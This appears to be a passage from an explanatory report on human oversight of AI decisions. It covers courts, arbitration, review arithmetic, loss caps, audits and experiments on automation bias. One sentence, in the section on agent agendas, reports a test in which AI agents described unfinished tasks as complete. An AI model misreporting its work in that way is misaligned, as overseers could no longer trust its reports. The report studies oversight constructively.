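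Neals adopted a written AI policy. Wingate now requires a second person to review every draft and has staff attach printed copies of the cases cited in it. The federal courts' administrative office had issued interim guidance that July, telling staff to verify AI output and cautioning against delegating core judicial functions to AI.

A false citation can also come from a lawyer. In *Shahid v. Esaam*, a divorce case from 2025, a Georgia trial judge signed an order drafted by the husband's lawyer that relied on cases that did not exist. The Georgia Court of Appeals threw out the order and fined the lawyer $2,500.

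A judge had to issue all three orders before they had any effect. Printing the cited cases is a good remedy for invented precedents because anyone can see whether a case exists, but it would not reveal that a summary had left out the losing side's best argument.

### Arbitration with an AI arbitrator

In arbitration, the parties agree to let a private decision-maker settle their dispute, so the arbitrator's authority comes mostly from their contract. The American Arbitration Association, a non-profit that administers arbitrations, introduced an AI arbitrator in November 2025, starting with construction disputes that the parties were willing to have decided on documents alone.

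Both sides must opt in to using the software. It sorts the claims and evidence, then summarises the parties' arguments and lets them correct the summary. It then analyses the dispute and drafts an award with reasons. A human arbitrator reviews the draft, changes it where necessary and issues the final award. Letting the parties correct the summary is a useful safeguard, because they know their case better than any reviewer. However, they can't tell from the summary whether the software has weighed the evidence sensibly, so the arbitrator has to check that.

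Deputat (2025), in *Civil Justice in the Age of AI*, would class a court that worked this way as having a human on the loop, because the software drafts the whole decision and the judge can simply approve it. The arbitrator is in the loop if the test is what happens when the person does nothing, since an unsigned draft binds nobody. Deputat's label still reflects how little the person may contribute.

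Some companies want to remove the human decision-maker altogether. Since 2025, the American start-up Fortuna Arbitration has marketed a program called Arbitrus as an arbitrator that decides by itself. Estonia's justice ministry denied in 2022 that it was developing a robot judge for small claims, though articles often say the country has one.

If the losing side in an arbitration refuses to pay, the winner needs a court to enforce the award. French law requires the arbitrator in a domestic case to be a natural person, so a purely automated award would fail there. The US Federal Arbitration Act has no such express requirement. It lets judges set an award aside for reasons such as corruption or an arbitrator exceeding their powers, but generally not for factual errors. A judge might therefore enforce an automated award without anyone having checked whether it was right. In the EU, the AI Act's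 high-risk rules will also cover AI that decides disputes in arbitration, if the outcome has legal effects for the parties.

### Whether consent or an appeal is enough

Two building firms with lawyers can sensibly agree to a cheaper, less careful process. Consent means less when a consumer gives it in the small print of a phone contract, and an accused person who would otherwise wait months in jail for a hearing is hardly free to refuse. The stakes matter too. A participant in a discussion reported by Village Magazine could accept an AI tool for a £500 dispute over a used car, but not for sending someone to prison or taking children into care.

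Courts already issue some orders without a human decision. Under Germany's payment order procedure, a creditor applies for an order and a court computer can process the application. Nobody examines whether the debt exists, and the court discloses this in the order. If the debtor objects within two weeks, the case can go to an ordinary court, which considers the claim from the beginning. This system uses fixed rules rather than AI, but it shows that a later human decision can reasonably replace an earlier one when objecting is easy, the debtor needs no reasons, and the judge owes the computer's order no deference. Even so, a debtor who ignores the order can end up having to pay a debt that never existed.

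An ordinary appeal is a weaker protection because it costs money, the appellant has to identify an error, and appeal judges often defer to the first court on the facts. The Wisconsin Supreme Court reviewed Loomis's sentence only for an erroneous use of discretion and accepted the sentencing judge's statement about the scores. Deputat suggests varying the safeguards with the value and complexity of a civil claim, and also considers how to stop losing parties from abusing a right to challenge AI-assisted decisions. If everyone who lost could demand a new human hearing, courts might save little time by using AI.

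The European Court of Human Rights drew a comparable distinction in two 1984 rulings. In *Öztürk v. Germany* it accepted that an administrative authority may fine a driver for a minor traffic offence if the driver can challenge the fine in a proper court. In *De Cubber v. Belgium* it held that a criminal court must itself be impartial, even if a higher court can review its judgment. By analogy, an automated first decision with a full human rehearing might be acceptable for a parking fine or a small unpaid bill. The case for a human first decision is much stronger for a prison sentence, because the defendant may already have served part of it by the time an appeal succeeds.

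## What calculation shows about human review at machine speed

Human review improves decisions only if the reviewer has time to examine them and is right often enough. Simple arithmetic shows when these conditions fail. The figures in the examples are assumptions chosen to keep the sums easy to follow, except those taken from a named study.

### Time to react

Suppose a trading system acts every 100 microseconds, or 10,000 times a second, and a person needs 0.25 seconds to react to a signal. The system acts 2,500 times before the person can press a button, let alone work out what went wrong. If the signal is an alert that takes the full five seconds EU trading rules allow, the system acts another 50,000 times before the alert arrives.

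*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described the same difficulty in industrial plants. If a computer decides faster than a person and takes more into account, nobody can check in real time that it is following its rules. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable. The operator could follow the details only if the computer worked at a human pace, which may defeat the purpose of using it.

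### How many reviewers it takes

A bank can avoid the reaction problem by holding each decision until somebody has read it, but it then needs enough reviewers to read them all. One million decisions a day at two minutes each take about 33,300 hours. If a reviewer works six productive hours a day, the bank needs about 5,600 reviewers on duty every day. If each person works 220 days a year, it must employ about 9,200. The trading system would need 1.3 million reviewers for a session of six and a half hours.

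*Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) gives the general condition V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of outputs, L is the review time each one needs, and C is the reviewers' total available time. A bank with only 1,000 reviewers could give each of its million decisions about 22 seconds. Naito cites evidence from patent offices that when promotion left examiners with fewer hours per application, they searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid.

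Hiring more reviewers helps only for a while if the workload keeps compounding. In Naito's model, doubling their number delays overload by 2.6 years if the workload grows by 30% a year. The model is uncalibrated, and Naito limits it to fields where anyone can submit material, such as patent applications or court filings. A hospital whose caseload depends on how many patients it has may well keep up.

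A more accurate AI doesn't necessarily reduce the number of mistakes that get past reviewers. If its error rate halves but it makes ten times as many decisions, reviewers who catch the same share of errors will miss five times as many as before.

### When review adds errors

Even with enough reviewers, review can make results worse, because people also reject outputs that were right. Let *e* be the AI's error rate, *d* the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and *f* the share of its correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly overrides. The error rate after review is:

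*e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

The first part is the AI errors that remain after review, and the second is the new errors the reviewer introduces. The table covers 10,000 decisions, assuming that *d* is 0.6 and *f* is 0.05.

| AI's error rate | AI errors | Errors left after correction | Correct outputs overridden | Error rate after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 400 | 450 | 8.5% |
| 5% | 500 | 200 | 475 | 6.75% |
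| 1% | 100 | 40 | 495 | 5.35% |

The reviewer is equally skilled in all three rows, but a more accurate AI leaves fewer errors to catch and more chances to override a correct output. Review reduces the error rate only if *ed* is greater than (1 − *e*)*f*, or equivalently if *e* is greater than *f*/(*d* + *f*), which here means an AI error rate above 7.7%. To improve on an AI that errs 1% of the time, a reviewer who still catches 60% of errors must wrongly override fewer than about one correct output in 165.

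This calculation assumes that each case has one right answer and only two possible outcomes, such as granting or refusing a loan, so overriding a correct output always creates an error. It also assumes that all mistakes are equally bad and that *d* and *f* stay the same as the AI improves. Some models assume more reliable reviewers. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) deliberately assumes that reviewers are always right, to isolate the effects of other factors, which means that review can never do harm in its model.

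Review can be worthwhile even when it increases the number of mistakes, if the mistakes it prevents are much worse than the ones it adds. Suppose a hospital reviews only the head scans that its software has cleared, and 1% of them show bleeding that the software missed. If the reviewer wrongly overrides the software, a healthy patient gets another scan. With the same reviewer as before, the total number of mistakes rises more than fivefold, but review is worthwhile if a missed bleed is more than 8.25 times as bad as an unnecessary scan, which it surely is.

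### Choosing which cases to review

The bank could instead send a reviewer only the decisions its software marks as uncertain. Suppose the software gets 100 of 10,000 decisions wrong and marks 500 as uncertain, including 60 of the errors. The same reviewer corrects 36 of those 60 errors and wrongly overrides 22 of the 440 correct decisions, but never sees the other 40 errors. The error rate falls from 1% to 0.86%, and for a million decisions a day the bank needs about 280 reviewers on duty instead of 5,600.

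Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, also includes the cost of the reviewer's time. Review is worthwhile if the chance that the AI is wrong exceeds the error rate after review by more than the cost of review divided by the loss from an error. Suppose 2% of reviewed cases are still wrong and each review costs £2. If an error costs £100, a bank should review cases with more than a 4% chance of error. If an error costs £10,000, the threshold falls to just over 2%. A single confidence threshold for every kind of decision is therefore a poor rule. Lonkar also proposes setting the acceptable error rates and the review capacity before testing. Under this proposal, a system does not qualify to act alone if no threshold satisfies both.

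Selective referral works only if the software's confidence reliably predicts its errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability, one system needed humans to review 39.2% of cases and the other 29.6%.

Reviewing some unflagged cases as well partly protects against errors the AI misses. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated AI flagging of payment errors in America's food assistance programme. When the AI caught only 60% of the errors it could detect, 17 jurisdictions met the target by reviewing flagged cases alone, while 25 met it by combining this with ordinary review.

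Reviewers also have to decide how long to spend looking for errors. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models a case where finding an error takes five minutes on average, fixing it takes ten, and missing it leads to 600 minutes of lost time later. Checking is then worthwhile only when the AI's error rate is above about 0.85%. Above that rate, a worker who judges the risk correctly lets errors through at a constant 0.85%, because they check less as the AI improves. A better AI therefore saves time but does not make the final work more accurate until it is good enough to leave unchecked. *Queue & AI* (2026) adds that checking one draft keeps other tasks waiting, so the risk must be higher for a check to be worthwhile.

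A worker who trusts the AI too much will finish sooner and miss more errors. Lijo tested this on an AI reviewer rather than people, using briefs with figures from company filings. When told that the AI drafting the briefs made errors one-tenth as often as it really did, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when given the true rate.

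### Why rare errors are hard to notice

The reviewer's skill is unlikely to stay constant as errors become rare. Drawing on experiments by Mackworth, Bainbridge wrote that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention on a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) describes Mackworth's 1948 study as the first major laboratory work on sustained attention. *An investigation of cardiac vagal tone over time* reports that the decline in attention was most marked after 30 minutes of a two-hour task, but that later research found it can begin within five minutes.

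Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026) explain in *Advances in vigilance research* that psychologists agree that attention declines but disagree about why. *Conflict and control in error monitoring during sustained visual discrimination* describes two main camps. According to overload theories, monitoring uses up a limited mental resource, while according to underload theories, it is so undemanding that the mind drifts. The cause matters to employers because tired reviewers need breaks, while bored ones may need more varied work. Two studies that Lupiáñez and colleagues discuss found a smaller decline when people were more motivated or interested, which is hard to explain by exhaustion alone.

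People miss rare things even when they are not tired. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) note in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* that making the target rare in visual search experiments can raise the share that people miss from 10% to 30–40%. Their analysis of 62 comparisons from 29 publications found that people demanded more evidence before reporting a rare target, but did not consistently get worse at telling targets from other items. Professionals such as radiologists showed no reliable advantage over novices. Feedback after every answer made people demand even more evidence, probably because it mostly confirmed that no target was there.

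These results may not transfer exactly to someone reading loan files. Few of the studies tested targets that appeared less than 1% of the time, and smaller studies reported larger effects, so the average effect may be too high. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) favours a different explanation, based on an experiment with 60 people.

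A reviewer who demands more evidence before overriding the AI catches fewer errors but also wrongly overrides fewer correct outputs. For the AI that errs 1% of the time, if *d* falls to 0.4 and *f* to 0.01, the error rate after review is 1.59%. This is much better than 5.35% but still worse than no review. If the reviewer accepts everything, the error rate stays at 1%, and the bank pays the reviewer's salary without reducing errors.

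*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends planting known errors among the real cases and measuring how many the reviewer catches. Planted errors might also keep reviewers alert. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people overseeing AI agents caught more hidden defects immediately after a visible failure, but the advantage shrank when a correct result came in between. Bainbridge warned, however, that operators would stop trusting a system if somebody artificially increased its failures. Making operators keep a log does not ensure that they pay attention either, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

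Skills also fade without practice, so Bainbridge thought the most reliable systems might require the most operator training. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* applies this irony to AI agents, whose overseers have to step in on the rare, difficult cases that automation leaves them least prepared to handle.

### Checking AI with similar AI

A reviewer who cannot read everything may use a second AI to check for errors. Suppose the first system is wrong 1% of the time, and the second catches 90% of those errors when its own mistakes are unrelated, leaving 0.1% of outputs wrong. But if the two systems were trained on similar data, and the second misses half of the first one's errors for the same reason the first made them, it catches 90% of only the other half. That is 45% of all the errors, which leaves 0.55% of outputs wrong. A person who looks only at the cases the second system flags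 will never see the shared errors.

Agreement between the two systems may also make the person too confident. Ben Yaakov et al. describe earlier research in which people trusted predictions more when these were based on overlapping information, although such predictions are often less accurate. Naito objects that somebody must also check the AI verifier, and that a person who approves its results without checking the verifier is certifying work nobody has reviewed.

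Another AI can still be a useful check if it makes different mistakes, and sometimes a much simpler check is enough. Lonkar gives the example of software that reads a payroll payment of 480,000 as money coming in. The account's running balance then no longer adds up, which exposes the mistake without using a similar model to check it. The reviewer also needs to see the original document, because numbers can add up by coincidence.

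### Limiting the loss in advance

People can still limit in advance how much damage a system can do before it stops. The maximum loss is the rate of action times the largest loss per action times the time to stop. If an agent makes ten payments a second of up to £50 each and takes a minute to stop, it can lose at most £30,000. If nobody notices the fault for an hour, the maximum loss rises to £1.8 million.

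The time to stop runs from the first faulty action, so it includes noticing the problem and deciding what to do. A person can shorten it only so far. Software can stop the agent sooner by enforcing a pre-set limit on the total amount paid. A £5,000 cap would halt the agent after 100 payments, or ten seconds, before anyone had looked at the screen.

The bound holds only if the software enforcing it works independently of the agent and the figure for the largest loss per action is correct. A £50 payment cannot lose more than £50, but some trades can lose far more than the amount initially invested. If 20 agents share the same fault, the possible loss is 20 times as large. Bainbridge concluded that failures that develop within seconds require a reliable automatic response, and that engineers should not build the plant if they cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

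### Auditing a sample

People can check a random sample to estimate how often the system is wrong, which a limit on losses does not show. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of finding no errors in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For an error rate of 0.1%, this chance drops below 5% at about 3,000 cases (2,995 by Lonkar's calculation). An auditor who checks that many and finds no errors can rule out an error rate of 0.1% or more with 95% confidence. At two minutes per case, 17 reviewers can finish the audit in one day.

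One error in the sample raises the required number to about 4,700. The calculation also assumes that the auditor recognises every error, and one who recognises only 60% needs about 5,000 apparently clean cases. Lonkar warns that cases may not be independent, since 3,000 invoices from a few suppliers with the same template are weak evidence about other suppliers' invoices. And if the provider updates the model, the old sample may no longer represent it.

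A system can pass an audit and still do a lot of harm. With an error rate just under 0.1%, a system making a million decisions a day could get almost 1,000 wrong every day, and the audit would not identify the people affected.

### Setting an agent's terms beforehand

Limits on money and speed leave open what an agent should do within them. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) propose that the principal write a "normative agenda" before the agent starts. Their example is a research leader whose AI secretary handles dozens of messages an hour. Approving every reply is impractical, and a periodic review of totals would be too coarse to protect what the leader cares about.

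The agenda states what the secretary should achieve, what it may and may not do, what it should weigh when the rules don't settle a question, and when it must hand a matter back. The leader later reviews the secretary's actions and revises the agenda. Suppose the secretary declines a series of meetings, each for a good reason, but over a week most of the refusals go to students seeking supervision. Nobody would notice this from a single refusal, but the leader sees the pattern, realises that the agenda never mentioned supervision, and adds it.

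Nobody can foresee every case. Bainbridge made the same point about operating procedures, which leave operators to fill the gaps, but an agent working alone has no operator to fill them. Baum and colleagues accept that an agenda can never be complete, so they rely on repeated revision and on triggers that return unfamiliar or uncertain cases to a person. Revision comes too late for the students who have already missed their meetings, though, and a trigger based on uncertainty will not work if the agent is confidently wrong. Triggers also take up reviewers' time. If agents hand back 1% of a million daily decisions, reviewing them at two minutes each takes 56 people.

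Baum and colleagues also acknowledge that good outcomes depend partly on luck, because the principal may not have thought of the considerations that later turn out to matter. They add that agendas and inspection records can create an illusion of control if nobody uses them to change what the agent does. Inspectors cannot rely on the agent's own account alone, since a test that Baum and colleagues cite found agents reporting unfinished tasks as complete.

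A cap on losses partly addresses the objection about unforeseen cases, because it applies whatever the cause. It does not help when a single action does the damage, such as when the secretary sends an unpublished manuscript to the wrong person. If such actions are rare and the software can recognise them, the principal can realistically approve each one. Where an agent cannot reliably follow its agenda, or people cannot inspect and revise it, Baum and colleagues would postpone the high-risk uses.

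## What controlled experiments show about people checking AI

In a controlled experiment, researchers usually know the right answer to each case and can choose when the AI will be wrong. They can therefore measure how many of the AI's mistakes people catch and how many correct outputs they reject, which calculations about human review otherwise have to assume. But nobody's treatment, loan or liberty depends on the result, so participants may try less hard than they would at work. They may also try harder because someone is watching.

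### Doctors who received wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate the output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the doctors received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

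In a trial of diagnostic advice from ChatGPT, doctors given unaltered advice scored 84.9% on average for their diagnostic reasoning, and doctors given advice with errors in half the cases scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. If the errors didn't affect scores on the other cases, the loss on the flawed ones was about 28 points. Using the advice was optional, but about 70% of participants in both groups did, according to NEJM Clinician. The trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether ChatGPT did more good than harm overall.

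Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) used mistakes the AI made on its own in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. Forty-six dermatology doctors from 21 countries each answered 16 exam-style questions. For each question, they then saw the answer from CORA, a system that looks up and cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports. The doctors judged whether the citations supported CORA's answer and could then change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as they corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

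Doctors gave up a right answer much more often when a citation seemed to support CORA's wrong one. In 48 decisions, the doctor had started with the right answer and CORA was wrong. Doctors kept the right answer in 23 of the 25 decisions where no citation seemed to support CORA, but in only 8 of the 23 where at least one did. These numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign the citations at random, so the questions with convincing citations may have been more misleading in other ways.

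Even so, the result points to a problem with laws that require a reviewer to consider the evidence. These doctors did consider it, but it came from the system that was wrong. California's SB 947 would address this problem better than a rule that only requires the reviewer to look at the file, because it would make an employer's reviewer compile separate evidence.

### Doctor alone, AI alone and both together

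*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) compared 101 American generalist physicians with and without AI. The cases came from questions that doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford. Each physician wrote treatment plans for six patients: two with ordinary reference tools, two with GPT-5.4, and two with any resource they liked. Specialists had already rated thousands of possible actions as helpful or harmful, and software scored the plans against those ratings.

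Physicians scored higher with AI than without it, but lower than many AI systems working alone. Some never opened the chat. Those who did exchanged an average of 1.8 messages with the AI per case, and often left out appropriate recommendations it had made. Adding all of the AI's recommendations to their own plans would have raised their scores above GPT-5.4's. The doctors and the AI must therefore have made partly different mistakes, which is when a second opinion is most useful.

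The scoring may exaggerate the AI's lead. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their software often counted an action as missing when the plan implied it but didn't state it. A doctor who leaves out a follow-up appointment because it seems obvious therefore loses points that a language model gets by listing everything.

Changing how doctors work with AI may narrow the gap between their scores and the AI's. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) built a version of GPT-4 that compared its own diagnosis with the doctor's and set out where they agreed and disagreed. Seventy American doctors worked through up to six cases each. They averaged 75% with conventional tools, 85% when they consulted the AI first, and 82% when they gave their own answer first. The AI alone scored 87% in the detailed results (90% in the abstract), which was not significantly better than doctors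 using it. But the AI gave only 30 answers, so the trial could easily have missed a real difference.

Everett and colleagues were responding to a disappointing result from an earlier study. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) tested whether access to a language model helped doctors diagnose written cases. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that, among the 50 participants, the median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could have been due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors who had no access to it.

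The table lists these trials alongside the dermatology study. The published counts for that study imply that CORA alone was right in 87.5% of the decisions. The percentages measure different things from row to row, so they can be compared only within a row.

| Study | Doctors alone | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chanda and colleagues | 70.8% | 82.6% | 87.5% |
| Everett and colleagues | 75% | 85% (AI first), 82% (doctor first) | 87% |
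| Goh and colleagues | 74% | 76% | 16 points above doctors alone |

Results for treatment decisions look similar. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a 2025 trial in which doctors using GPT-4 scored higher on patient-care tasks but took longer, and did not necessarily do better than GPT-4 alone. It also warns that the size of the benefit varies by model, study design and type of case, and that publication bias, the tendency of journals to print favourable results, is a substantial risk.

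Average results can also hide differences between more and less experienced users. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, lists of possible diagnoses from a language model improved the performance of less experienced doctors but not of specialists. When the model's output was biased, the less experienced doctors lost much of their gain.

In most of these trials, the doctor makes the diagnosis and the AI gives advice. An insurance clinician reviewing a queue of finished recommendations has less reason to think through each case from the beginning, and so probably checks the AI less well than the doctors in the trials did.

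### Earlier studies of radiologists

Two older experiments with radiologists reached nearly opposite conclusions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2023 experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each to a standard category of suspicion. The researchers prepared a suggestion for each mammogram and presented it as the output of a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the product seem credible, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

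When the supposed AI suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience chose the right category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced group managed only 19.8%, the middle group 24.8% and the most experienced 45.5%. Experience helped, but even the very experienced readers got more than half of these mammograms wrong. The experiment measured how people respond to something they believe is AI. A real product would make different mistakes, probably less often.

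*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) found that radiologists made too little use of AI. Giving them the AI's predictions did not improve their performance on average, but giving them contextual information about the patient did. According to a summary by Empirical Economics of AI, the study used 227 radiologists and 324 chest X-ray cases, and measured "automation neglect", the tendency to give the AI's prediction too little weight. A hospital that wants radiologists to add something to the software should therefore make sure they see the patient's history.

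### Lending and hiring

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre on whether professionals correct a discriminatory AI. The 1,411 participants worked in banking or human resources in Italy and Germany.

The researchers first had 528 members of the public play the applicants. Each did sums for five minutes as a stand-in for job performance. Each also received a loan of play money, which tripled, and decided how much to repay. The team used the results to train two kinds of AI. The "generic" AI took gender and nationality into account, and favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat. The "fair" AI used only age, education, income and an interview score.

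Each professional then chose between two applicants 12 times, with help from the fair AI, the generic AI or neither. Their pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed. The researchers told the people using the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

Professionals given the unfair AI followed its advice as readily as others followed the fair AI's, but neither group followed the advice very often. Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the AI's recommendations.

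The AI's advice still changed whom the professionals chose. Without AI, they tended to favour women and Germans. With the fair AI, the preference for women disappeared but the nationality bias remained. With the generic AI, they discriminated against women and Italians.

The overseers often overrode the AI, but their overrides did not remove its discrimination. They used them partly to pick the kind of applicant they already preferred. A regulator who counted overrides at this imaginary bank might have taken the high number as evidence of independent judgement and concluded that Article 14 of the AI Act was working.

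In 13 follow-up interviews, participants said they would generally put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, and asked for better guidance on when to override the AI. The full report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), recommends monitoring the decisions that people and AI make together, because testing the AI alone would miss biased overrides. It also recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance.

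The experiment's tasks, doing sums and returning play money, are poor substitutes for doing a job and repaying a mortgage. The typical payment was about €5. The professionals could not phone an applicant or ask for another document, so the experiment cannot measure what a loan officer contributes by gathering new information.

*Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026) describes a higher-stakes experiment in which participants acted as loan officers. An AI predicted the risk of default, and participants decided whether to approve real $10,000 loans from a private American lender. They were more likely to override the AI if an explanation showed that it penalised non-white or female borrowers, even though following its recommendation would have made the most profit.

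But when participants' bonuses depended on repayment, they asked for the predictions and avoided the explanations. Chan considers this consistent with wilful ignorance. The avoidance faded when the explanations were described as purely financial or left out the borrowers' demographics. A bank could therefore give its officers full access to the reasons behind a score, as several laws require, but discourage them from looking through the way it pays them. This result makes the European Data Protection Supervisor's condition that an overseer must have the right intention seem less vague.

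People may follow a biased AI more closely when they have no other basis for choosing. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes a University of Washington experiment in which participants chose three of five candidates to interview. Four of the five had equal credentials, and details such as names signalled their race. When the simulated AI suggestions were moderately or severely biased, participants' choices mirrored the bias. The professionals in the Commission's experiment could compare applicants' education and income, which gave them more reasons, good and bad, to disagree with the AI.

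### Judges, risk scores and the appearance of fairness

Nobody knows the correct sentence in a court experiment, a problem that medical experiments mostly avoid. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compared GPT, Gemini and Claude with 123 retired judges on two fictional cases involving rape and violence. The models' sentences varied less than the judges' did, and all the models stayed closer to the judges' average sentence than the judges themselves did. The paper presents this closeness as evidence that well-prompted models could sentence more accurately.

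Greater consistency is valuable, because a defendant's sentence should not depend on which judge hears the case. The claim about accuracy is weaker. Any system that reliably gives a typical sentence will score well on this measure, even if it overlooks what makes a case unusual. Paul Magnaud, who acquitted the mother who had stolen bread, would have scored badly. Two cases are also a very small sample.

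The comparison also doesn't test how judges decide when the model advises them instead of replacing them. A risk score may predict reoffending better than judges do and still not improve their decisions, if they follow it in the wrong cases or use it to justify what they already wanted to do.

A person's involvement changes how fair a decision looks. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which 7,651 participants evaluated sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions. Participants considered a decision by an algorithm less fair than one by a human. When a human reviewed the algorithm's recommendation and kept the final say, this gap disappeared overall, even if the review was minimal. It closed completely among white and conservative participants, but not in every group.

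This finding matters for the argument that a human in the loop makes a decision legitimate. If the public is satisfied with a judge who barely reviews a case, public confidence gives a court little reason to require a closer review. The finding also supports Ben Green's worry that an oversight requirement can make a flawed system acceptable. But Chen and colleagues measured the reactions of people reading about decisions. A defendant who discovers that the judge spent ten seconds on the file may feel differently.

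### Which remedies worked

The most popular remedy is to have the AI explain its answers. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, with 101 American radiologists who each diagnosed 20 patients from a short description and a scan. One group worked without AI. The others saw either GPT-4's diagnosis only, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with short reasons, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

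Step-by-step reasoning from the AI raised radiologists' accuracy by 12.2 percentage points compared with working alone. The bare diagnosis and the ranked list raised it by 5.0 and 2.5 points, which could have been due to chance. The ranked list also seemed to make radiologists more likely to follow the AI. When the first diagnosis on the list was wrong, they chose it in 63% to 80% of cases, depending on whether the accompanying explanation was correct. They chose a wrong bare diagnosis in 25% to 31% of cases.

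Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the AI's reasoning helps doctors find its errors, but their own figures make this doubtful. Radiologists accepted wrong diagnoses about 30% of the time when they saw step-by-step reasoning, no less often than when they saw only the diagnosis. GPT-4 was also right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step, against 75% when it gave only a diagnosis. When the researchers looked only at cases where the AI's correctness was the same in every format, the reasoning had no significant effect. That comparison leaves out the cases where the format could matter most, so it doesn't prove that explanations are useless, but much of the gain from showing the reasoning may have come from GPT-4's better answers.

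Other evidence on explanations is discouraging. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) describes a study of 228 experienced evaluators of innovation proposals, which found that explanations may lead to worse decisions than a recommendation alone. DHInsights reports that an AI that sounded confident easily swayed lay people judging pictures of skin lesions.

*AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 731 participants that help explain the mixed results. Explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem unaided. A loan officer can quickly check the explanation that an applicant missed three payments, but has nothing to check if the explanation is that the applicant resembles other people who defaulted.

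A second remedy is to make people commit to a judgement before they see the AI's. *AI Watchdog* reports that in one-off decisions, this and similar measures reduce automation bias more reliably than explanations do. But three such measures failed when 373 participants made psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence. Of these tasks, that is probably the closest to a judge's use of a risk score. The measures worked least well for people who do not enjoy effortful thinking.

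The medical trials also give little support for having doctors answer before they consult the AI. Everett and colleagues found no significant overall difference between doctors who answered first and doctors who consulted the AI first, although those who saw the AI's answer first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. The AI also seemed to be influenced by the doctor's answer when given that answer with the case, despite instructions to analyse the case independently. In the dermatology study, everyone answered first, but they still abandoned the right answer in 15 of the 23 decisions where a citation seemed to support CORA's wrong one.

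Showing people how accurate the AI is likely to be has worked better. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested this on 72 doctors trained in AI. They used recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests, and each recommendation came with a traffic light and a numerical rating, which averaged the judgements of three language models from different families. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (uncertainty range 1.4 to 13.9).

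The trial cannot separate the effect of the benchmark figure from that of the traffic light. A more serious limit is that the researchers planted the errors, so the three other models were not especially likely to make the same ones. The light would be green if all the models made the same mistake.

Training alone is not enough, since the Pakistani doctors had 20 hours of it and still scored 14 points lower when given bad advice. The trial had no untrained doctors for comparison, so it is unknown whether the training helped.

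Prompts that make people question a particular output look more promising. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) studied people writing with AI help. Asking them to examine the assumptions behind the AI's plan reduced overreliance without adding to their mental load. Participants found a what-if exercise more helpful, however, so a company that chooses safeguards by staff preference may choose the wrong one. Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) reports a field experiment in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to evaluate the AI's recommendations critically.

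### How far the AI's accuracy explains the conflicts

Some of the disagreement between these studies comes from their different comparisons. Doctors with AI usually do better than doctors without it, so the AI helps them. But they usually do no better than the AI alone, which means their review does not improve on the AI's decisions. Both results can occur whenever the AI is clearly better than the doctor.

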